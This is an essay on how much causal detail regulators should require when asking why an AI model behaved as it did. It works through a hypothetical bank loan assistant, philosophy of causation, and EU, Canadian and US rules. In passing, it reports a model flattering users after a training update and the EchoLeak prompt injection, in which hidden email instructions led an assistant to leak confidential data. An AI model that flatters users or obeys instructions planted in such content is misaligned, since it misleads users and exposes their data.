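# How much causal detail regulators should require when they ask why an AI model behaved as it did

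## What can be explained about a model, and to whom

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out and state why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a given result, or why it tends to behave as it does. Regulators care about it because AI systems now help banks decide on loans and doctors read scans, and someone has to be able to check the results. Credit law, data protection law, medical device regulation and the European Union's general AI law, the EU AI Act, each address it in their own terms. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that even financial authorities define the word in several ways.

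A modern model's behaviour is hard to explain largely because so many things shape it, some of them years before anyone uses the model and others in the second before it answers.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one short piece (a token) at a time. Its developers train it on examples instead of writing rules for its replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of this process. Developers first collect material from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. In pre-training, the first and most general round of training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units (neurons) joined by connections of varying strength (weights). When the network makes a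 mistake, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers do not choose the individual weights by hand or write the model's features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that appear to stand for single concepts. Both result from training.

The resulting model has learned much about language and the world but is not yet a dependable assistant, so developers fine-tune it, which in the broad sense means any training after that first general round. They may train the model on a smaller set of examples from one field, such as radiology. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, often according to human raters' preferences. Each kind of training changes the weights again.

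A model's provider is the firm that develops it and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or a hospital. Deployers usually use a system, which combines one or more models with a chat window, filters, web access and other software. One company's customer service chatbot may well run on another company's model.

The deployer usually steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its documentation page *System prompts* that the prompt in its own apps supplies the current date and encourages habits such as a particular format for computer code. Businesses that build on Claude write their own prompts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its models to behave, gives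 the example of an airline whose prompt forbids discussing current weather. The airline need not tell the model why, and a customer may never see the instruction.

To answer a question, the system combines the system prompt, the user's message and any documents it has fetched into a single text. The network uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system randomly draws one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get two different answers.

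A credit-scoring model is a much simpler object. It takes a fixed list of input variables about an applicant and turns them into a number. In the plainest version the calculation is a weighted sum:

score = w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × missed payments

The lender approves applicants whose score passes a cut-off. The weights come from records of past borrowers, so this model also has training data, but it has no system prompt and always gives the same applicant the same score. Anyone who knows w₂ can calculate how many points an applicant would lose for another thousand euros of debt. Many lenders now use models too complex to interpret this way, though the list of input variables is still fixed. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text and may have billions of weights.

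### Five true answers to one question

In a hypothetical case, a bank's website has an assistant that answers questions about personal loans. The assistant runs on a language model that the bank buys from another firm. The bank lends to self-employed people who can show two years of accounts. A freelance translator with five years of accounts asks how to apply, and the assistant replies that self-employed people would do better not to apply. Other self-employed customers get the same advice. Why does the assistant give this advice?

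| Level of explanation | A true answer | The repair it points to | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The translator wrote "I work freelance". With "I have a permanent job" in its place, the assistant explains how to apply. | Strip employment status from messages before they reach the model | The bank |
| System prompt | The bank's instructions include the line "Do not encourage applications that are likely to fail." | Rewrite the line, or add the bank's real lending criteria | The bank |
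| Fine-tuning choices | The provider rewarded cautious answers to questions about money. | Change what earns a reward and fine-tune again | The provider |
| Training data | The pre-training text held many stories of lenders turning freelancers away and few of lenders accepting them. | Rebalance the text and train again | The provider |
| Internal components | A feature that responds to self-employment strengthens another that goes with loan refusals, and this makes discouraging words more probable. | Weaken the connection between the two features | The provider, or anyone else with access to the weights |

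All five answers can be true at once because they describe different points in one process. If changing any one of these causes would have changed the reply, then the bank's prompt did harm only because the model already associated freelancers with refusal, and that association did harm only because something in the conversation triggered it.

The repairs differ in cost and reach. The bank can rewrite a line of its prompt in an afternoon, but the association stays in the model's weights, so another bank with a similar prompt may get the same bad advice. A new training run would help all of the provider's customers but cost far more. Some direct edits to a network have made models worse at unrelated tasks, according to work cited in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025).

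Three of the five levels correspond to established research fields. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to divide credit for a model's output f(x) on an input x. Feature attribution gives a score φᵢ(x) to each part of the input, such as a word or pixel ("feature" here does not mean a concept inside the network). Data attribution gives a score ψⱼ(x) to each training example, and component attribution gives a score γₖ(x) to each neuron or other internal part. All three explain the same output and share many of the same techniques, but they score different candidate causes.

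The levels for the system prompt and the fine-tuning choices come from the study of accidents. Ezell and colleagues include the system prompt and the provider's learning methods among the causes to consider when an AI system does harm, alongside training data and the circumstances of use. The borders between levels are partly a matter of convention. A system prompt reaches the network as text, in much the same way as a user's message, but it has its own level because a different party writes it and can change it. Ezell and colleagues similarly advise analysts who are unsure how to classify a cause to choose the category that best helps them find a remedy.

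Two incidents from 2025 show how much a developer's ability to explain its model's behavior can vary. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, a short text that staff can read and change back. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had begun to flatter users. OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the flattery.

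### Who asks, and what for

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose that researchers judge explanations of neural networks by the decisions they make possible. This test also suits regulation, because people who demand an explanation usually want to act on it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), on explainable AI and the AI Act, uses a list of five interested groups: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. For regulatory purposes, developers can be left out because they mostly supply explanations. Users don't need a separate category, since they are either the deployer's own staff or, like the translator, people whom the system affects. Regulators should be split in two, because approving a system is different work from investigating an accident. That leaves four groups who ask for explanations: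 deployers, affected people, regulators who approve systems and regulators who investigate accidents.

The affected person wants to contest a result or get a better one. They may never use the system themselves, just as a loan applicant does not operate the scoring model, but *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) observes that it shapes their rights and outcomes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a layperson may be best served by a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the result to change. Their example is a mortgage that the bank would have approved had the applicant's average debt been 15% lower. The translator needs to know only that the word "freelance" set off the advice and that the bank has no rule against freelancers. She can then apply anyway or complain, whereas a list of neurons would not help her argue her case.

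The deployer wants to use the system safely. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a doctor with a tool that estimates patients' risks, who wants an overview when first learning to use it and, later, the reasoning about the current patient. The bank similarly needs to know which customers get bad advice and whether a new prompt has fixed the problem, but it may have trouble finding out. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other firms had supplied the models.

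A supervisor, the authority that approves or inspects a system, has to judge whether the system complies with the law. Sources disagree about how technical an explanation it needs. Orgad and colleagues match policymakers and auditors with "system-level summaries". The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, expects supervisors and auditors to need more comprehensive technical information than policyholders do. The two views are compatible if the supervisor starts with a broad summary and uses technical detail when it doubts that summary. The supervisor first needs to know whether the assistant discourages self-employed people across thousands of conversations, and a summary can establish that.

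The investigator has to assign responsibility for a failure and see that someone corrects it. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) calls a system accountable if it lets people place the blame when an output turns out wrong, and distinguishes this from the trustworthiness that ordinary users need, which means giving them good reasons to accept an output. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information they could name possible causes, including weak filters in Microsoft's software and the model's failure to tell a stranger's commands from the user's, but they could not tell which had mattered most. To find out, an investigator would need the logs, the model's written reasoning and a record of changes to the system.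 At the bank, the same kind of record would show whether the bad advice began on the day the bank edited its prompt or the day the provider updated the model, which bears directly on who is responsible.

A single explanation will rarely suit all four. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality that regulators and auditors require may conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

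### One reply and a general tendency

The translator asks about one reply, which calls for a local explanation of what drove that particular output. The supervisor asks about a pattern, which calls for a global explanation of how the model behaves overall. For the weighted sum used in credit scoring, the two explanations are nearly the same because the same weights determine every applicant's score.

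A language model's reply depends on the exact text it received, the version of the model and random sampling. To reconstruct a particular reply, an investigator needs the text, the version and the setting that controls the randomness, and the records may not last. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored. If the translator complained after three months, the records might already be gone.

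To test for a general tendency, the bank or its supervisor could send the assistant a thousand loan questions in pairs that differ only in whether the customer is self-employed, and count how often it advises against applying in each case. This works even if all the old logs are gone. But the resulting rates do not establish what produced the translator's reply, which might have depended on some other phrase in her message. Likewise, an explanation that fits her conversation may not hold for the next customer.

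### Explanation and disclosure

Firms sometimes respond to a demand for reasons by handing over material such as computer code, model weights or policy documents. This is disclosure, and it becomes explanation only when someone connects the material to the behaviour in question. European law already makes this distinction. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, summarises a judgment about an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the firm behind the check must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the firm claims trade secrets, it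 must show the material to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Disclosure can also mislead by omission. Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its Claude apps, but Willison, who blogs about language models, concluded in September 2026 that crucial portions remained unpublished. His evidence was partly the model's own description of the extra blocks of instructions it had received, which supports his conclusion but does not prove it. Askell and colleagues' published statement of intentions for Claude cannot by itself explain what Claude did on a given occasion. They acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the ideals in the document. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, people struggle to predict a model's behaviour even with full access to its weights. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework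 for explanation methods, makes the general point that a transparent model does not automatically meet the need of the person who asked.

A regulator who writes a duty to explain therefore has to decide how much causal detail to require, at which of the five levels, and for which asker. Too little detail may leave the translator unable to object or the investigator unable to find the fault, while too much may obscure the relevant cause, expose trade secrets or cost more than the decision is worth. This choice involves both causal proportionality, which concerns how specifically a cause must be described to account for its effect, and legal proportionality, which concerns how heavy a burden the law may impose to achieve its aim.

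## How to tell whether a cause is described at the right level

All five answers about the bank's assistant give real causes, so a regulator cannot choose between them by asking which is true. Philosophers of science face the same problem when they ask whether to explain a person's action by a belief or by a brain state. Much of their recent work on this problem starts from one account of what a cause is.

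### Changing one thing and watching another

On the interventionist account, which the philosopher James Woodward has developed at length, X causes Y if changing X while holding other things fixed would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes, on this view, as handles for manipulating their effects. A barometer's reading falls before a storm because both depend on air pressure, but the reading does not cause the storm, since pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain.

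The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this difference. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that someone has observed that X equals x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. A storm is more likely when a barometer is observed to read low, but setting the reading low does not change the probability of a storm.

Suppose the bank edited its prompt on the day the provider updated the model, and complaints began the next morning. The bank can see from its logs how often bad advice goes with the new prompt, but it can't tell from them which change was responsible. It can separate the two by running the old prompt on the new model. The tester must also ensure that the change affects the advice only through the thing under test. The encyclopedia gives the example of a useless drug that seems to work because being given it has a placebo effect.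 Similarly, deleting a line from the prompt also shortens it, which could itself affect the advice, so a careful tester would replace the line with a harmless one of the same length.

The size of a causal effect is then a difference between two settings of the cause:

effect = P(Y | do(X = x)) − P(Y | do(X = x′))

This number can depend on the other causes at work, so it holds only for a stated set of them. For the bank, these include the model version, the rest of the prompt and the mix of customers.

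### The pigeon and the scarlet target

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced causal proportionality with the example of a pigeon that pecks only at red targets. She pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being scarlet and its being red both seem to explain the peck, but "scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would not have pecked at a crimson one.

A proportional cause is enough to produce its effect, and nothing less would have been enough. Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes this precise using "screening off", where x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. The target's redness screens off its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. Its being coloured does not screen off its redness, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target. "Red" therefore describes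 the cause with the right amount of detail.

The bank's prompt can be tested in the same way. Suppose a tester sends the assistant 1,000 loan questions from self-employed customers who meet the bank's criteria, and it advises 620 of them against applying. When the tester replaces the line "Do not encourage applications that are likely to fail" with "Steer customers away from loans we would probably refuse", the assistant advises 610 against applying. When the replacement is a line about how long loan decisions take, the number drops to 50. The right description of the cause is therefore "an instruction to discourage doubtful applications", which is like "red". The exact wording is too specific, like "scarlet", and "an instruction about loans" is too broad, like "coloured". If the bank blames the exact wording, an employee may rephrase the line and leave the fault in place. If it blames all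 instructions about loans, it may delete useful ones.

Some philosophers reject proportionality as a test of whether a causal claim is true. Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, discusses an objection by Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. The claim that X = 3 caused Y = 6 is more specific than necessary, since X = 22 would have had the same effect, but it hardly seems false. Woodward agrees and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim can imply a dependence that does not exist, as "she pecked because the target was coloured" does, or omit one that does, as "she pecked because the target was scarlet" does. A regulator could likewise reject an explanation with the first fault as wrong and send back one with the second as incomplete.

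### Comparing the levels

"Scarlet" describes a target in more detail than "red" does, whereas a prompt line and a fine-tuning choice are different things, and either can change without the other. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, notes that proportionality applies straightforwardly only to descriptions that differ in how detailed they are. Regulators can therefore use proportionality to decide how much detail to require within a level, but they cannot use it alone to choose between the prompt and the fine-tuning.

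It would not help either to demand that the true cause screen off all its rivals, making them irrelevant. Yablo calls this stronger demand superproportionality and calculates that causes would rarely meet it. If each candidate has an even chance of screening off any other, the chance that no candidate meets the demand is 56% with two candidates and 98% with five. The bank has five levels of explanation, so an investigator who insisted on a single real cause would probably find none.

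The tester can instead measure all the effects of each change, including side effects. The figures below are invented. For comparison, the assistant advises against applying in response to 40 of 1,000 matching questions from customers with permanent jobs.

| Change | Bad advice per 1,000 | Causal effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | | |
| Replace the prompt line | 50 | 0.57 | Of 1,000 customers who do not qualify, the assistant warns 820 instead of 900 |
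| Undo the fine-tuning step that rewarded caution | 180 | 0.44 | It mentions risk in 510 of 1,000 answers about investments instead of 940 |
| Suppress the self-employment feature | 90 | 0.53 | It answers 610 of 1,000 tax questions from self-employed people correctly instead of 900 |

The three effects add up to 1.54, far more than the 0.62 that needed explaining. They overlap because the causes work together, and removing one also removes a condition the others need. These figures therefore can't be used as shares of the blame.

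For the bank, the prompt line is the best description of the cause. Replacing the line brings the count almost down to the level for customers with permanent jobs and changes little else. Details about features would barely improve the bank's forecast of what happens when it removes the line.

The size of an effect is a poor guide on its own, though. Switching the assistant off would cut the bad advice to zero, but nobody would accept "the assistant was switched on" as the explanation. Woodward's idea of specificity explains why. A specific cause has many possible settings that produce correspondingly different effects, as a dial does, whereas a switch only lets something happen or stops it. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott 2017) applies the idea to biology, where the presence of one protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part. Biologists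 say that such a protein merely permits the process. Similarly, the power switch permits the bad advice, while the wording of the prompt can shape it in many ways. Woodward also calls a cause specific when it has few other effects. The fine-tuning step is less specific in this sense because it changed the assistant's answers about money in general.

His other criterion, stability, is how well a causal relation holds up when background conditions change. The prompt line might have the same effect however customers phrase their questions, yet do no harm in another provider's model. That difference matters little to the bank, which uses one model, but a regulator who wants to warn other banks about the line needs to know which models it affects this way.

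### When the answer changes

The same complaint can have a different explanation at another bank. The next table, also invented, repeats the case above in its first column of results. The other two columns show different causal patterns behind the same 620 cases of bad advice.

| Change | Causes work together | Advice persists under every prompt | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | 620 | 620 |
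| Replace the prompt line | 50 | 610 | 600 |
| Undo the fine-tuning step | 180 | 70 | 590 |
| Do both | 40 | 65 | 45 |

Suppose the tester tries thirty prompts, including an empty one, and the count of bad answers always stays between 590 and 640. P(bad advice | do(prompt = x)) is then nearly the same for every x tried, so the prompt makes almost no difference and it would be wrong to blame it. The fine-tuning choice makes the difference, and because its effect holds under so many prompts, the provider's other customers probably have the same problem.

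The last column shows how testing one change at a time can mislead. The prompt line and the fine-tuning step are each enough to produce the bad advice, so removing only one changes little, and a tester who tried them separately would conclude that neither was a cause. Interventionism avoids this mistake because, as Franklin-Hall explains it, X counts as a cause of Y if changing X changes Y in some background circumstances. Here, replacing the line cuts the count from 590 to 45 once the provider has undone the fine-tuning step. An investigator therefore needs to test combinations of changes, some of which require the cooperation of both the bank and the provider.

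### When a short account is true of a large network

Any explanation of a network's internal workings has to leave out nearly all the detail. A researcher might report that the assistant first classes self-employed people as likely refusals and that the prompt line then leads it to discourage them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions under which such a high-level account is a true summary of the network rather than just a plausible story.

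The researcher must first align the high-level account with the network. They assign each variable in the account its own group of network components, then specify which patterns of activity in that group correspond to each value of the variable. For example, they might specify which patterns mean "likely refusal". They may leave some components out.

The account must then give the right results under intervention. Suppose someone changes the components in one group. They can run the altered network and translate the outcome into the terms of the high-level account, or they can make the matching change in the high-level account and work out what follows. If the account is an exact summary, both routes lead to the same place for every change that has a counterpart in the account:

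τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the high-level account. The letter i stands for the change to the network, ω(i) for the matching change to the account, "Solve" for the resulting state, and τ for the translation.

Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment amounts to ignoring some variables, merging groups of others, and merging values. They connect the first and third of these steps to the philosophers' criteria. Ignoring a variable is safe if the remaining causal relation is stable when that variable changes, and Yablo merges values when he treats scarlet and crimson alike as red.

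Researchers can test a causal explanation with an interchange intervention, which transplants activity from one run of a network into another. Suppose a network finds the larger of two numbers by adding their sum to the gap between them and halving the result. The explanation that it checks which number is larger and passes that one on predicts every output correctly. To test this explanation, researchers could run the network on 7 and 4 but replace its record of the gap with the one from a run on 2 and 5. The second number was larger in that run, so the explanation predicts that the network will now pass on its second number, 4. But the gap is 3 in both runs, so the network still computes (11 + 3) ÷ 2 = 7, which shows that the explanation misdescribes the process.

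At the bank, the researcher would run the assistant on a self-employed customer's question and record the activity of the components that supposedly represent "likely refusal". The researcher would then copy that activity into the assistant while it answers a customer with a permanent job. If the account is right, the assistant should discourage that customer too, and the reverse swap should make it stop discouraging a self-employed customer. The researcher would switch off random sampling before the test because Geiger and colleagues' theory covers deterministic models.

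Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the network and the account give the same output. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they agree in 290 of 500 swaps that should cause discouragement and in 470 of 500 that should prevent it. The accuracy is 760 ÷ 1,000, or 0.76. Much of the shortfall is expected because the account predicts bad advice for every self-employed customer and the assistant gives it to only 620 in 1,000. The score also depends on which swaps the researcher samples, so a provider could raise it by choosing easy cases. A regulator who relied on the score would have to specify the cases as well as the pass mark.

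Asiaee (2026) reports in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that work from 2023 extended these methods to large language models and made interchange interventions practical outside small, controlled settings. Concepts in these models are often spread over overlapping sets of neurons, so researchers have to swap patterns of activity that many neurons share.

### Who chooses the variables

All these tests start from a list of variables, and Franklin-Hall argues that interventionism has no good way to choose them. The pigeon example favours "red" only because the implicit comparison is between scarlet and everything that is not scarlet. If the comparison is between a scarlet target and a cyan one, the pigeon pecks at the first and ignores the second, so "scarlet" passes the test as well as "red" does. Similarly, if the bank compared its exact prompt line with an empty prompt but not with any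 paraphrases, it would find a large effect and could blame the wording.

Franklin-Hall shows that the obvious remedy, requiring a variable that covers every way the effect could come about, produces explanations that are too broad. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, so the best explanation would be that she saw red or was fed or tickled or stimulated. Favouring stable explanations does not rule out this long list. The list works only if many background conditions hold, but one can add those conditions to it, which makes the explanation perfectly stable and almost empty. In the bank's case, the explanation would be that the message, the prompt and the model were in one of the combinations that lead to bad advice.

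The philosopher John Campbell proposes a more practical limit in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*. As Franklin-Hall summarises his proposal, we should prefer variables that we can manipulate now. We can change what people do much more easily by talking to them than by altering their neurons, which is a reason to explain their behaviour psychologically. Franklin-Hall objects that the right explanation would then depend on the tools available at the time, and that astrophysicists explain a great deal that nobody can manipulate.

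That is a serious problem for a general theory of explanation, but a smaller one for regulators, who usually want an explanation so that somebody can change something. Regulators would still have to decide whose tools count. If only the provider's own tools count, a provider that had never built the means to test its fine-tuning choices could claim that they were beyond its control. It would be safer to choose variables that a competent firm in the provider's position could change, and to include the paraphrases and alternative prompts that a bank might realistically write.

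### Whether deeper explanations are better

There is also a case for always describing the components. Franklin-Hall points out that an explanation that opens a black box answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A driver knows that pressing the pedal makes the car accelerate, while someone who understands the engine also knows what happens when a part fails. An account of the assistant's features might likewise predict which untested prompts will set off the bad advice. It might also be more stable, if the link between the features holds under every prompt.

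Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and manipulate every component of a neural network exactly. The complete low-level facts are therefore available, which is not true in many sciences. But having every weight does not by itself bring understanding, so the extra answers in the low-level detail are useful only to someone who can extract them. The provider's engineers can sometimes do this, but the translator cannot.

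Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, builds on this difference between people by arguing that a system is opaque only relative to someone, so there are many black box problems. He uses a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to work out what each stakeholder needs to know. Marr distinguished what a system computes and why, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. The translator is asking about what the assistant does, whereas an engineer who has to remove the fault without spoiling the answers about tax needs to know the procedure and the components.

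Regulators sometimes need evidence about causes they cannot control. A banking supervisor can give orders to a bank, but it cannot rewrite the prompt or retrain the model itself. If a line in the prompt is at fault, the supervisor can have the bank change it within days. If the fine-tuning is at fault and the supervisor has no authority over the model's provider, it can only tell the bank to get a corrected model or stop using this one. To justify that order, it needs evidence about the fine-tuning, which neither it nor the bank controls.

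## Legal proportionality: when a demand for explanation is justified

Evidence about fine-tuning has to come from the provider, which may object that the authority is demanding too much. EU law judges such objections by a standard test called proportionality. An authority that restricts someone's rights must pursue a legitimate aim, use a measure that can advance it, go no further than necessary, and keep the burden in fair balance with the benefit. As Araujo, Carmo and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits restrictions only when they are necessary to serve legitimate Union interests or to protect other people's rights. The Charter protects the provider's business and intellectual property, but also the customers' personal data and right to equal treatment, so the authority has to weigh these rights against each other.

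Legal proportionality, unlike causal proportionality, also depends on who bears the burden of producing a description and how it will be used. An account of the assistant's self-employment feature could therefore be accurate and well matched to the fault but still be more than the authority is entitled to demand.

### Two demands on one provider

Suppose an authority can legally demand evidence from the firm that provides the bank's model, as some authorities can under the EU AI Act. The firm also hosts the assistant and keeps every version of its prompt. The authority is considering two letters. In one, it would demand the model's weights and an account of the neurons behind the bad advice. In the other, it would demand dated prompts, records of recent training and the results of tests on questions from self-employed customers.

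Either letter has a legitimate aim if the authority wants to find out why the assistant turns away customers who qualify and to stop this from happening. The authority needs to state its aim that specifically, because any disclosure would serve an aim of "transparency", and the rest of the proportionality test would then rule out almost no demands.

A measure is suitable if it can contribute to the aim, even if it cannot achieve it alone. The records meet this test because they would help trace the bad advice to a new prompt or model. The weights help only an authority that can experiment on them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time, and they warn that supervisors may struggle to understand even inherently interpretable models. An authority without specialists could not tell whether the provider's account of the neurons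 was true.

Suitability also matters when an authority wants explanations for a bank's own staff. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, has warned that explanations do not necessarily help staff notice when a system is wrong for a particular case, and may make them rely on it too much. An authority that demands explanations so that staff can catch errors should have some evidence that explanations help them do so.

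The demand for weights is most likely to fail the necessity test, which requires the authority to choose the least burdensome of the measures that would achieve its aim equally well. If the records show that replacing one line of the prompt cuts the bad advice from 620 cases per 1,000 to 50, the authority can order that change without seeing the weights. But if thirty different prompts make no difference, and undoing each recorded training step makes little difference, the records don't explain the behavior, and a demand for evidence about the internal components becomes much easier to defend. Even then, the authority may not need its own copy of the weights if it can direct experiments on the provider's computers.

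The letter's request for records can also fail the necessity test. "Training records" might mean a short log of what the provider changed that spring, or every document in the pre-training data. The log is enough to establish when the behaviour changed, so the authority should request that first.

Canada's federal government has a practical way to reserve deeper access for cases that need it. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments that use proprietary software for decisions about people to preserve the government's right to access and test it, including every released version. The government can use this right when a specific audit, investigation or court case makes it necessary, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure, and it can bring in outside reviewers. Suppliers know about the right from the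 start but do not have to hand everything over in advance.

### What goes on the scale

A demand that passes the first three steps can still cost more than it is worth. In the bank's case, the main considerations against each letter are these:

| Consideration | Weights and an account of the neurons | Prompts, training records and test results |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Possibly months of specialist research | Days or weeks, if the provider kept its records |
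| Trade secrets | A competitor with the weights would have the whole model | The records reveal some training methods, which the provider can partly black out |
| Security | A thief could run the model and try to remove its safeguards | Prompts may reveal how to get round a filter |
| Privacy | The model may have memorised personal data | Test questions may include customers' details, which the provider can remove |
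| Usefulness | Low without specialists and computers | A banking supervisor can understand most of it |

Some of these objections affect how an authority should see the material more than whether it may see it. One example is trade secrets, which the EU's highest court has held that a firm can be made to show to an authority or court. Another is security. US banks have routinely sent regulators large volumes of sensitive information, a practice that has come under more scrutiny as cyber threats grow, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal banking agencies adopt coordinated approach to protect highly sensitive information* (2026). In July 2026 the federal banking agencies adopted a more flexible approach, in which banks and examiners work out how to provide access with less risk. The Federal Reserve (2026) says that the agencies will notify affected banks within 72 hours of discovering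 a material breach of confidential supervisory information, unless the law prevents it. Prompt notice would help a model's provider less, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

On the other hand, regulators have more reason to require detail when the possible harm is severe or permanent. A patient who missed a treatment because of a faulty risk score may not be able to get it later, whereas the translator who got bad advice about a loan can apply next week.

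An authority also has a stronger case for demanding an explanation when there is little other evidence of a model's mistakes. A hospital can often compare a model's diagnoses with what doctors later find, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A systematic mistake about those applicants could therefore persist for years, and an explanation of the refusals is one of the few ways to discover it.

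### How authorities scale explanation to risk

Canada has turned much of this weighing into a questionnaire. Before a federal department uses an automated system for decisions about people, it must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The total determines one of four impact levels. Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims scores 90 points for risk. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III, "high impact", covering 51% to 75%. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score:

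90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%

The system drops to Level II. Under the directive's 2023 text, the department then no longer needs its deputy head's approval to run it.

The duty to explain grows with the level. In the 2023 text, the department publishes a general explanation of common results at the lower levels. At the higher levels, it must give the person a plain-language explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service. The government has since amended the directive, and systems from before 24 June 2025 had to comply with the amended version by 24 June 2026, according to Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*.

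Financial authorities rely more on judgement. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend that authorities demand more explainability where a firm has to justify decisions to customers or regulators, or where a wrong output could be expensive. For critical activities, an authority could require either a model that people can interpret directly or explanation techniques that reveal enough about a complex one. They also suggest that an authority could permit a model that falls short of the standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models, the shortfall is limited and the firm adds safeguards. These might include repeated tests of the model's consistency, closer human oversight and a circuit breaker that automatically stops the model in extreme conditions.

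Whether safeguards can replace an explanation depends on why the explanation is needed. If the authority wants to prevent large losses, a circuit breaker may work as well as an account of the model's reasoning, and at lower cost. But it doesn't help a refused applicant find out whether the bank used the wrong income figure. She needs the reason for her own refusal, however reliable the model is on average.

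The paper's proposal for capital rules is a clear example of a safeguard that works without explanation. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Some banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a model that underestimates the risk leaves the bank with too little capital. Under the international rules known as Basel III, an output floor limits how far the bank's own figure can fall below the one from a standard method:

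risk-weighted assets = max(own models' figure, floor × standard figure)

The floor is 72.5%, so if the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that authorities could set a stricter floor for complex AI models, or allow them only for certain risks and exposures. If the floor were 85%, the bank would have to use €85 billion. A floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody knows why the model is wrong.

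Insurance supervisors have a wider set of options. Their international association, as summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, advises them to require insurers to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially where a system materially affects customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer could use complex AI only to challenge and refine a traditional model, or deploy it together with explanation tools. If the risks are high or the tools are poor, it could choose a simpler model. If it cannot make a very complex system explainable enough, it should consider guardrails and human oversight, and document them. The summary gives no clear point at which an insurer must replace a risky, opaque system rather than keep it under extra controls.

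In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance for banks with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It calls for more rigorous oversight of material models, where materiality combines a model's purpose with how much of the bank's business depends on its output. For an immaterial model, a bank may need to do little more than list it and watch for changes. A bank can check that a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it. Where that is impractical, the agencies also accept interpretability measures or benchmarking, which means comparison with other models. Benchmarking could show that a new credit model refuses far more self-employed people than the old one, but the bank would need another method to find out why.

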